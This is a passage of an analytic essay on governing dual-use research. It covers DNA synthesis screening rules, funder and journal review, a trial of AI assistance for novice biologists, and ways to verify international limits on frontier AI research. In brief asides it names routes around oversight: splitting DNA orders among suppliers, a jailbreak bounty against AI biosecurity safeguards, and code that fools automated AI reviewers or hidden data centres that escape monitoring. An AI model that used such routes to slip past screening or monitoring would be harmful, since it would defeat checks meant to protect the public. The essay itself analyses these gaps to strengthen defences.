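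Nobody can yet say whether the policy has prevented a dangerous finding. In July 2026 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects flagged the year before would stay paused until detailed guidance was ready. Agencies had until mid-November to provide that guidance, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still advised researchers to watch for it. The pause shows that a funder can stop work quickly, but it is harder to determine whether it stopped the right projects. Some have now been paused for well over a year without a decision on whether the ban applies to them.

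Funders can also influence what scientists buy. In 2018 Esvelt suggested that journals, universities and funders boycott companies that sell DNA without screening orders for dangerous sequences. He estimated that governments could make screened DNA much cheaper than unscreened DNA with a 50% subsidy, at a cost of about $500 million a year. NIH has since adopted a rule similar to the boycott, which from July 2027 will require the scientists it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening rules. This rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous experiments, because auditors can check purchase records.

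### Legal liability

A scientist who publishes a dangerous paper is unlikely to pay damages if a stranger misuses it. Victims would have to trace the attack to that paper and show that the scientist should have foreseen it. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech would make their case even harder. A pandemic would also cost far more than any laboratory owns, and damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt a laboratory don't deter it any further.

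In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed including the risk to the public in the cost of a study, for instance by requiring laboratories to insure against it. A laboratory would then have a financial reason to choose the safer of two experiments before doing either. But the insurer would have to set a premium for an event that has hardly ever happened, and might set it badly.

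It is easier to hold someone liable for a lie. The 2025 order makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, using language from the False Claims Act, which penalises people who cheat the government. Mondaq warns institutions that a false certification could expose them to claims under that law. The government can recover three times its losses, and a private person who brings a successful case on its behalf keeps a share. A technician who knows that a supervisor's statement is false therefore has a reason to report it, and such reports may uncover more violations than random audits would. But the law covers only knowing or reckless falsehoods, so it doesn't apply to a scientist who sincerely misjudged the risk.

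### Codes of conduct

Codes of conduct are less demanding and rely on scientists' colleagues for enforcement. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which Chinese and American experts developed with an international network of science academies, contain ten principles that institutions can adapt. In 2024 more than 170 protein designers signed voluntary commitments, including one to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

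Neither document sets a penalty, and there is little evidence on whether such codes change behaviour. They may still help a junior researcher who wants to object to an experiment and would rather cite a principle than her own opinion. Disapproval can also be a serious sanction in a small field where researchers depend on each other for invitations and references. It matters much less to an amateur or to a company scientist who doesn't publish.

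### Impact statements at AI conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported the idea but warned that it could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research, because authors might write the statement only after finishing the work, to avoid rejection.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues later read a sample of the 2020 statements and found that they discussed issues such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied widely in how specific they were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers and concluded that a requirement to write them needs better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

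These studies show what authors were willing to say, not whether anyone changed or dropped a project. A conference can easily check that a statement exists, but judging whether it is honest takes a reviewer who understands the possible misuse at least as well as the author. And for a truly dangerous result, a very good statement would show readers how to misuse the paper.

### Bounties and prizes

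Bug bounties reward people for reporting software flaws to those who can fix them. In 2013, Matthew Finifter and colleagues studied the bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, and estimated that paying bounties was between two and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring experts to look for flaws. Each programme had cost a little under $600,000 over three years.

Software makers that offer bounties for security flaws have to compete with other buyers. In 2019 the broker Zerodium, which resold flaws to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for one kind of attack on Android phones. Few software makers paid close to that, so their bounties mainly attracted people who already preferred to see the flaw fixed, or whose discoveries were not valuable enough for a broker.

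Bounties suit software because the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them. A reward for demonstrating a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous, however, would pay people to create hazards. AI companies have used bounties more safely, to test their own safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get one of its systems to answer ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers with a single trick. Applicants needed approval and had to keep their findings confidential, so the company rewarded the work while restricting access to the results.

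Prizes can pay for defences directly. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. The winners received $4 million. Even a prize for defence can produce dangerous knowledge, because a program that finds flaws in order to repair them could also help an attacker.

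### Do scientists notice the danger?

An incentive has no effect on a scientist who never thinks about misuse. In 2009 the National Research Council published a survey of nearly 2,000 American life scientists. About 15% said they had already avoided a project, left details out of a talk, or made a similar change because they were concerned about misuse, although no rule required it. Most of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more concerned than average.

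The National Academies concluded in 2017 that most life scientists still knew little about biosecurity. The newer survey in *Unmet Expectations* suggests the same. These sources used different questions and samples, so they can't show a trend.

The written statement in the 2026 policy may matter more for inattentive scientists than the penalties do, because it makes every applicant consider the question at least once. The policy also requires annual training. Both could become routine, as the impact statements did, if applicants learn which answers are expected.

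### Whom incentives cannot reach

Losing a grant will not deter someone who intends to cause a catastrophe, and that person may not expect to live long enough to stand trial. Penalties also require identifying the culprit. The FBI took about seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001, even though few people worked in the kind of laboratory the spores came from.

Penalties for publishing come too late as well. A five-year funding ban may discourage the next scientist, but the paper stays public. The threat of punishment can even delay the response, because a scientist who realises she has made something dangerous may be afraid to tell anyone. Partly for this reason, Conjecture's policy promises leniency for honest mistakes, whereas the US policy allows penalties for failing to recognise a danger.

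Supporters of incentives can reply that the people who produce dangerous findings are rarely the people who would misuse them. The H5N1 and horsepox teams wanted to prevent disease, and Joliot wanted to develop nuclear power. Such people care about grants, credit and their colleagues' respect, and they can also be persuaded by argument. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might evade immune defences. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up, though no penalty forced her to. US policy now treats the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research.

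The reply is right about most scientists, but Esvelt points out that "just one well-meaning scientist" can release a hazard irretrievably. Influencing most scientists may therefore not be enough, and the effect depends on the size of the field. In the earlier example, where ten people hold a finding, incentives that halved each person's chance of mistakenly releasing it would cut the overall chance of release from about 40% to 22%. With 100 holders, the same incentives would cut it only from about 99% to 92%.

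## What can institutions and technical defences do instead?

Incentives work only on people who care about the reward or the penalty. A company that refuses to make a dangerous piece of DNA stops the buyer no matter what he cares about, and a vaccine protects people from a virus no matter who released it. Structural responses like these can act before a dangerous finding exists, by changing which research gets done, or after people know the finding, by making it harder to use or less harmful.

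### Review before the research begins

A funder that reviews a project at the planning stage can change or drop it before there are any results to restrict. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes a US National Academies report, written after the anthrax letters of 2001, that listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance. They included experiments that would make a pathogen spread more easily, make a vaccine ineffective or hide an infection from diagnostic tests. In Britain, three large funders began checking grant applications for potential misuse in 2005.

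The US government later combined this list with its list of select agents. In *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016), Sam Weiss Evans explains that a project needed review only if it had federal funding, used a listed agent and involved one of the seven kinds of experiment. A scientist can check such lists in a few minutes, and two scientists will usually get the same answer. But the rule left out most work on gene drives, as well as the artificial synthesis of poliovirus, one of the experiments that had prompted the effort.

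The US policy of July 2026 instead defines the work it bans by its possible outcomes. It can therefore cover unlisted pathogens, but it leaves more room for argument. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

Rappert argues that funders should judge whole lines of research as well as single projects. In 2005, for example, scientists published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and then a reconstruction of the virus. Those papers came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies, so funders could have asked years earlier whether they wanted the series to continue. The World Health Organization has argued that only stopping the research would completely remove the risk of misuse, and that doing so is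 neither feasible nor advisable. Rappert replies that funders already turn down some lines of research in favour of others because they can't afford them all.

### Why do journals flag so few papers?

If no one objects to research at the planning stage, a journal may be the last body able to object. In 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. The publisher Springer makes a similar commitment in its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. It may ask for a separate peer review of the risk of misuse and may remove a paper after publication.

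Journals have seldom used these powers. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 for potential misuse and rejected none of them for that reason. Funders' figures are similar. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds.

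Perhaps very little of the research was dangerous. The team that screened 734 registration documents found nothing that anyone could readily misuse. Some researchers also change or drop worrying work themselves, so editors never see it. But the US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence after 2001, much of it on civilian research, and Rappert finds it remarkable that so much money for work on dangerous pathogens led to so few warnings.

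Editors may also be missing dual-use manuscripts. In the survey of life-science journals that Holtcamp describes, only 5.8% of respondents had reviewed one in the previous five years. An expert on a virus may know nothing about turning it into a weapon. Since most papers add a little to earlier ones, authors can usually answer an objection by pointing out that the worrying idea was already in print.

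Reviewers may notice the danger and publish anyway, because they assume that research is beneficial and want proof of harm. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have almost always published worrying virus research in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail about their safety measures. But according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or change details.

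Poor detection could explain why journals flagged only 28 papers, but not why they rejected none of them. A presumption in favour of research could explain the lack of rejections. A real shortage of dangerous papers would explain both. Independent experts could help settle which explanation is right by rereading a random sample of unflagged papers. Rappert complains that nobody systematically collects even basic data on how many papers are flagged and what journals then decide.

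### Can a rule single out the dangerous piece?

Lists of agents and experiments treat knowledge as a set of separate pieces, some of which an official can hold back. Sam Weiss Evans thinks this works if officials can tell which pieces are dangerous, know whom to keep them from, and are able to do so. A weapons laboratory comes close to meeting those conditions, but university biology doesn't, because thousands of laboratories work in the open and nobody knows who the adversary is.

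In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) make a related criticism of policy on synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things. They argue that policymakers overlook tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and working beside others and can't easily write down. A scientist who reads that another team grew a certain type of cell still has to learn to recognise when the cells look unhealthy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and some scientific training, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

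Producing a weapon also takes organisation. Marris and colleagues cite research on the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, where each stage from the laboratory to large-scale production needed different specialists who could work together. A published result is a small part of that effort. If this is right, withholding one paper does little to stop an amateur, who would probably have failed anyway. A well-funded laboratory with experienced staff could make better use of the paper, but it would count as legitimate under rules designed to exclude outsiders.

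Even critics of lists would keep them. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans calls them essential for known threats, but points out that new dangers are likely to come from research that no list covers. He describes researchers at an American drug company who did not realise that their software could help design chemical weapons until a security conference invited them to speak about misuse. He proposes training students to think about misuse and putting security specialists on grant panels, as one US government genome institute has done.

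He also praises an FBI programme whose agents get to know scientists over many years, so that a worried researcher knows whom to call. But an agency that watches scientists' training, resources and intentions learns much more about them than one that checks a list of microbes, so scientists may reasonably prefer the list, even if it is incomplete.

### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

Tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier if novices can acquire it without a teacher. Some synthetic biologists want to make their craft easier to learn, and promote the field partly on that promise. An AI system that answers questions during lab work might also make it easier to learn, even if the biology stays the same.

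*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals.

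The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

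The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at several intermediate stages. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes the estimate less reliable.

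The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although many biologists think this takes personal instruction. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Some tacit knowledge therefore seems easier to acquire than Marris and colleagues suggest. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials.

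The trial began in June 2025 with models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived during its last weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. They often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, a mistake that newer systems may make less often. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It is good evidence of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025, but we can infer little from it about what they could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

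### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists order synthetic DNA from a company, which can check each order before filling it. The check would work equally well against someone who learned what to order by reading a restricted paper, rediscovering the finding or asking an AI model.

Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains how his company and other suppliers screen orders for genetic sequences. They check who their customers are, and software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the planned use before deciding whether to fill the order.

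*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the poliovirus synthesis of 2002 drew attention to the danger, and that private groups responded before the government did. Two groups of suppliers wrote rival rules in 2008 and 2009, disagreeing about whether a fixed list of dangerous sequences could replace human screeners. A list is cheap and easy to automate, but the existing lists were incomplete. In 2010, one supplier's chief executive told a US bioethics commission that he had no clear answer for some genes.

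Comparing orders with known threats also works less well when AI can redesign a protein. Wittmann and colleagues tested software patches that reduced this weakness but did not remove it. Regulators have therefore wanted suppliers to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that a US standard of this kind was due to apply 11 days later, but that the guidance suppliers needed had not appeared.

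### The US screening policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the 2025 order. It replaces a framework of 2024, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes as a condition of federal life-science funding. The new policy has the same basis but adds independent testing and penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

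- Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
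- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.

NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Until now, suppliers have mostly vouched for themselves. Scientists who break the rules face the funding penalties set out in the 2025 order. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

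Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money may still buy from anyone. A supplier that also sells to federally funded customers might screen everyone for convenience, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack complains that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. This is the same problem as the two laboratories' race to publish, and it explains why many suppliers are asking the government to regulate them.

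Biosecurity specialists found other weaknesses, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought some of its wording was vague and worried about people who split their purchases among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. Manufacturers may offer to buy old machines back, but owners don't have to sell them. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much so quickly.

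Congress could extend screening to every supplier. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill, and NTI hopes that Congress will pass a combined version early in its next session. California has been considering its own law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

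A US law would not bind a supplier that sells only abroad, but foreign suppliers who want American customers might adopt its rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this could spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

When only some suppliers screen orders, screening protects more if buyers can't tell which suppliers would miss a dangerous one. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026)). If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of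 the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them and face no check. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public statements to leave buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

### Building defences early

Governments can also develop defences before anyone has the dangerous capability. Bostrom calls speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones "differential technological development". Gronvall, for example, wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, because these would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. A government can justify such spending without revealing which attack it fears, though it may struggle to decide how much to spend.

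Nicholas Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, warns that a scientific result leads to a defence only if further steps succeed. Companies have to develop a vaccine from the result, regulators have to approve it, and factories have to make enough doses. Someone then has to deliver the doses, persuade people to accept them and give the injections. If each of these six steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is only 53%. Evans doubts that a pandemic vaccine would reach the poorer countries where a new strain is most likely to emerge.

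Supporters of the H5N1 experiments said the results would help to produce vaccines, but that benefit depended on factories and clinics that might not exist. Evans's argument implies that a country that builds them gets more protection from published research and loses less if someone misuses it. He also recommends better disease surveillance, forensic methods for tracing an attack, and biosafety lessons in schools, since professional codes and export controls are unlikely to reach amateurs.

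For software, the equivalent is to find and repair flaws before attackers have tools as good as the defenders'. Project Glasswing tried to do this by first restricting access to a model, a selective response meant to gain time for a structural one.

### Verifying limits on AI research

A government could go further and ban a whole area of research so that no one makes the dangerous finding. MIRI, the institute that kept its research secret from 2018, now favours an international halt to work towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how countries that distrust each other could check that everyone was obeying such restrictions.

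Controlling computer chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. An agreement might therefore ban some research on better methods, and Scher leaves open exactly which. He lists 28 measures in four groups. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with companies and researchers who declare themselves, five with the use of known chips, and three with the spread of AI systems and methods that could help people evade the ban. These are some of the main ones:

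| Measure | What it could detect | What could escape it | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | A secret project that someone inside objects to | A small group that agrees with the project | Little, unless people make false accusations |
| Intelligence gathering | Unusual hiring, chip rentals or messages | A project that needs few people and few chips | Surveillance of people who may have done nothing wrong |
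| AI review of code | Banned methods at a declared company | Work on hidden machines, or code that fools the reviewer | Software reads all their work |
| Advance review of plans and papers | Mostly accidental violations | Anyone who doesn't submit a plan | They need permission to start and to publish |
| Review of AI training on known chips | A method developed in secret and then used in a large data centre | Training in a hidden data centre | Companies must open their code to inspection |
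| Secure workplaces without personal devices | Attempts to get around the other monitoring | Work done elsewhere | Conditions like those at a classified site |

Several of these measures have precedents. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Government inspectors have worked full-time at US nuclear power plants since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, but no country has used that right.

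Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects, and automated review the best way to monitor declared companies. Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. He cites Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading AI models with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. A group using so few chips could work almost anywhere. But its methods might fail at larger scale, and testing them there would take more chips, which would make the group easier to find.

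The number of people to watch depends on what the agreement bans. Scher estimates that tens of thousands have the skills to advance the best AI systems, but a count that included all software engineers would reach tens of millions. He guesses, speculatively by his own account, that criminalizing the research would cut research effort by 90 to 99%. As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors could monitor machines instead of people. This raises fewer legal objections, but AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than scientists.

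Scher acknowledges that governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that searches researchers' files for banned methods could also search them for criticism of the government. Rewarding whistleblowers carries much less of this risk, so a government could start there, though doing only that would catch fewer violations. Scher's paper lists possibilities, some of which need years of development, and he is unsure how well countries could verify such a ban.

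### How structural and selective responses compare

Restricting access is usually faster than putting a defence in place. A laboratory can withhold a file on the day it notices the danger, while the United States will have taken 25 years to get from the poliovirus synthesis to a screening rule with penalties. The gap is smaller when someone already runs the defence and can change it. The makers of DNA-screening software, for example, patched it before Wittmann and colleagues published. Restriction can also be slow to organise, as in 2012, when officials still had no channel for sharing the H5N1 details after four months.

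Structural responses are much better at reaching people nobody has heard of. A DNA supplier can refuse an order from a stranger who discovered everything alone and so never applied to a gatekeeper for access. This works only if the stranger has to pass a point where someone can intervene, such as a supplier or software that someone can repair. Biology has several such points, but a person who clones a voice on a home computer may not reach one until he makes the phone call, and a group doing AI research on eight chips may never reach one.

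A gatekeeper can quickly lift a mistaken restriction but can't take back a dangerous finding once it is released. Structural responses vary more in how easily they can be reversed. A future president could weaken the DNA policy without asking Congress, so it is easy to correct but also easy to lose. Vaccine factories are expensive, but they remain useful if the feared attack never comes. An inspectorate with access to every researcher's code would be harder to undo, because its officials would have a reason to keep it and a later government might find other uses for it.

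## When is restricting access justified, and who should decide?

Restricting a finding, rewarding restraint and building defences are all based on the idea that somebody ought to worry about misuse. Some eminent scientists have thought this was not their job. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, said that the use and misuse of knowledge were matters for politicians, engineers and technologists.

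### May scientists ignore how others use their work?

Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism. It differs from the view that governments should let scientists choose their own projects, because a scientist with complete freedom still has to decide how to use it.

He begins with other tools that have good and bad uses. Most people think that an arms manufacturer should consider what its customers will do with the weapons, and that a company selling cleaning chemicals should care if a buyer wants to make illegal drugs. Knowledge is a tool too, so anyone who wants to treat it differently needs a reason.

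One possible reason for scientists to ignore misuse of their research is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas replies that this value would then have to outweigh every possible harm. If it did, it would also outweigh nearly everything else, which would mean that governments should pay for hospitals and schools only insofar as these help science.

A rough forecast of how people will use a discovery is better than none, even though nobody can be sure of it. Misuse is more likely when a finding offers a clear route to a weapon that known groups want. A government deciding whether to let companies sell arms to rebels in a civil war faces similar uncertainty, and few people would excuse it for ignoring the consequences.

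Scientists also say that if they hold back, someone else will soon publish the same thing. Douglas's counterexample is the H5N1 dispute, in which influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause experiments that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year, although any of them could have resumed at any time. This is good evidence that a group can delay research. It is weaker evidence that a scientist acting alone can, because the leading laboratories paused together. Szilard's restraint in 1939 achieved little once Joliot decided to publish. Douglas adds that a scientist may have a reason not to join a group that does harm even if her own contribution makes no difference, just as some people limit their own carbon emissions.

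He finds the argument from the division of moral labour most promising. A defence lawyer may fight for her client and leave the judge and the rules of the court to produce a just verdict. Scientists might likewise pursue knowledge and leave a specialist agency to assess its likely uses. The agency would probably do this better than the scientists would, and it could assess a whole type of research at once.

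This argument works only if the agency exists and does its job. When Douglas wrote in 2014, research ethics committees mostly examined how scientists treated their human subjects, not what others might do with the results. Even with a good agency, a quick check by the scientist in cases of obvious and severe danger would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. Those are the cases that create a dual-use problem, so the argument excuses scientists only in the remaining cases, where they had little duty to check anyway.

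Douglas tentatively concludes that most scientists need not consider misuse most of the time, but must when the danger is clear and severe. The US government now requires applicants for life-science grants to submit a written statement, which is roughly the quick check he had in mind.

### An ethics of knowledge, and an objection about fairness

In *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge* (2010), Douglas and Savulescu argued that bioethicists paid too much attention to how scientists produce knowledge and too little to which knowledge they should produce and share. In their example, a biologist discovers how to make medical viruses cheaply on outdated machines that laboratories everywhere own. Poor countries could then afford treatments that only rich ones have. But every major army and terrorist group has the same machines, and one army or group could use them to make a virus capable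 of devastating humanity.

Society could leave the decision to the biologist, require her to consider the risk and then let her choose, or require an independent body to consider it before she publishes. It would also need a test:

- A precautionary test permits publication only if there is no serious risk of harm.
- A harm-benefit test permits it if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms.
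- A proactionary test permits it unless there is a clear and immediate risk of misuse.

The biologist would fail the precautionary test. She might pass the proactionary test if nobody knew of a group planning such an attack. The harm-benefit test would depend on estimates that nobody could make with confidence. The choice of test could therefore settle the case before anyone looked at the evidence. Douglas and Savulescu don't pick a test, but they suggest that the choice should depend partly on how people tend to err. If reviewers usually exaggerate risks, a precautionary test would stifle research.

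They also answer the objection that scientists are not to blame for what strangers do. Acting wrongly is different from deserving blame, so enabling a disaster can be wrong even if someone else deserves the blame for it.

Pierce replied in *Whose ethics of knowledge?* (2012) that putting an ethics of knowledge into practice could be as alarming as the misuse it is meant to prevent. Pierce asked who would decide, whose interests would count, and whether the effort could achieve its goal.

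The biologist's case shows why the question about interests is hard. A committee in a rich country would mostly represent people who already have good medicine and worry about terrorism. The patients with the most to gain from publication would probably have no seat on it, so the committee could follow its rules and still reach an unfair decision.

But those patients would also have no say if the decision were left to the biologist. She and a journal editor would make it, and both would benefit from a famous paper. An engineered epidemic would also probably do the most damage where health services are weakest. Pierce's objection is therefore a better argument for including more kinds of people in the decision and letting outsiders appeal it than for leaving it to the biologist.

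### What free-speech law can contribute

Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that governments may sometimes censor science. Their clearest case is a hypothetical laboratory that discovers an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. But they don't want officials to decide simply by weighing harms against benefits, because authoritarian governments also justify censorship by claiming that the speech is dangerous.

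Even honest officials can get the balance wrong. The public will blame them if they allow a paper that leads to an attack, but won't thank them for allowing one that leads to a vaccine ten years later, so they have a reason to exaggerate harms and discount benefits. Scientists who can't predict officials' decisions may avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Telling officials to give extra weight to scientific freedom would not help much, since they would still decide how much weight to give it.

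Evans and colleagues borrow two protections from free-speech law. One is the separation of powers, meaning that decision-makers should be independent of politicians and of agencies with a stake in the result. NSABB, the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers, falls short of this. NIH coordinates the board, can influence who sits on it, and is a main funder of the kind of research it reviews. In 2014, NIH dismissed the board's original members as concern about risky virus experiments was growing.

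The other protection is strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and is the least restrictive means of serving it. This standard would probably allow a restriction on the hazardous data and code for the AI-designed proteins of 2025. It would not allow a ban on the whole paper, because a ban would also have hidden from voters a weakness in DNA screening. Evans and colleagues consider a delay until a treatment exists, as in the botulinum case, milder than withholding a method indefinitely.

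They also need a way to decide which dangers justify restriction, and they take one from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. He argued in 1972 that a government may ban instructions for making bombs from household materials, but may not ban speeches in favour of revolution merely because they too could lead to violence. Free and equal citizens could agree to a ban on the instructions because it leaves them free to make up their own minds about politics, but they could reasonably refuse to let a government decide which opinions they may hear. On this view, a government may restrict a method for starting a pandemic, but may not suppress climate data on the grounds that they undermine its policies, as US environmental officials tried to do in 2003.

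Scanlon's distinction rules out many pretexts for censorship, but it cannot be used to determine how dangerous a particular virus is. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing laboratory accident could still claim that the details would help terrorists. Someone independent would have to examine the details to check that claim.

Critics also doubt that censorship can work when anyone can post a paper online and rivals abroad follow different rules. Evans and colleagues reply that how well a restriction must work depends on the stakes. If a finding could help someone kill billions of people, even an imperfect restriction might be worth having. They admit they have no answer yet for privately funded research, which many American rules don't cover.

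### Does secrecy weaken those who rely on it?

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more broadly that secrecy mainly benefits insiders, who gain power from knowing what others don't and can escape criticism. He argued that this weakens the country that relies on them, because nobody outside can correct their mistakes.

*The Progressive* gave a similar reason for publishing how the hydrogen bomb works. According to Douglas and Savulescu, the magazine argued that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Evans and colleagues cite the charge that secrecy also did economic harm by holding back civilian nuclear power in America, because only people in national security work and firms that could afford security clearances could use the information.

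They also cite evidence against Kantrowitz's view. A historical study of American national laboratories found that scientists who worked in secret could still choose interesting problems and discuss them with colleagues, to a degree many of them found tolerable. Secret research can evidently be productive when thousands of cleared people can criticise each other's work, but a restricted paper with ten approved readers has no such community.

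A large community of insiders can find technical errors, but its members may share an interest in continuing the programme. The public should judge whether the programme should exist, and for that people usually need to know its purpose, cost and risks, but rarely its method. Kantrowitz's argument is therefore strong against hiding that a restriction exists or the reasons for it, but much weaker against withholding a protocol for making a pathogen.

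### Six conditions

Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm, while too much constrains research through fear or excessive control. It recommends responses in proportion to the risk. To apply that advice, a gatekeeper needs something more specific. Restricting access to a finding is easiest to justify when:

1. Misuse would do severe harm.
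2. Other people will not soon reach the same finding.
3. Researchers can separate the dangerous part from the rest.
4. The gatekeeper can identify honest users and admit them.
5. Somebody will use the time gained, for instance to build a defence.
6. No milder measure would do.

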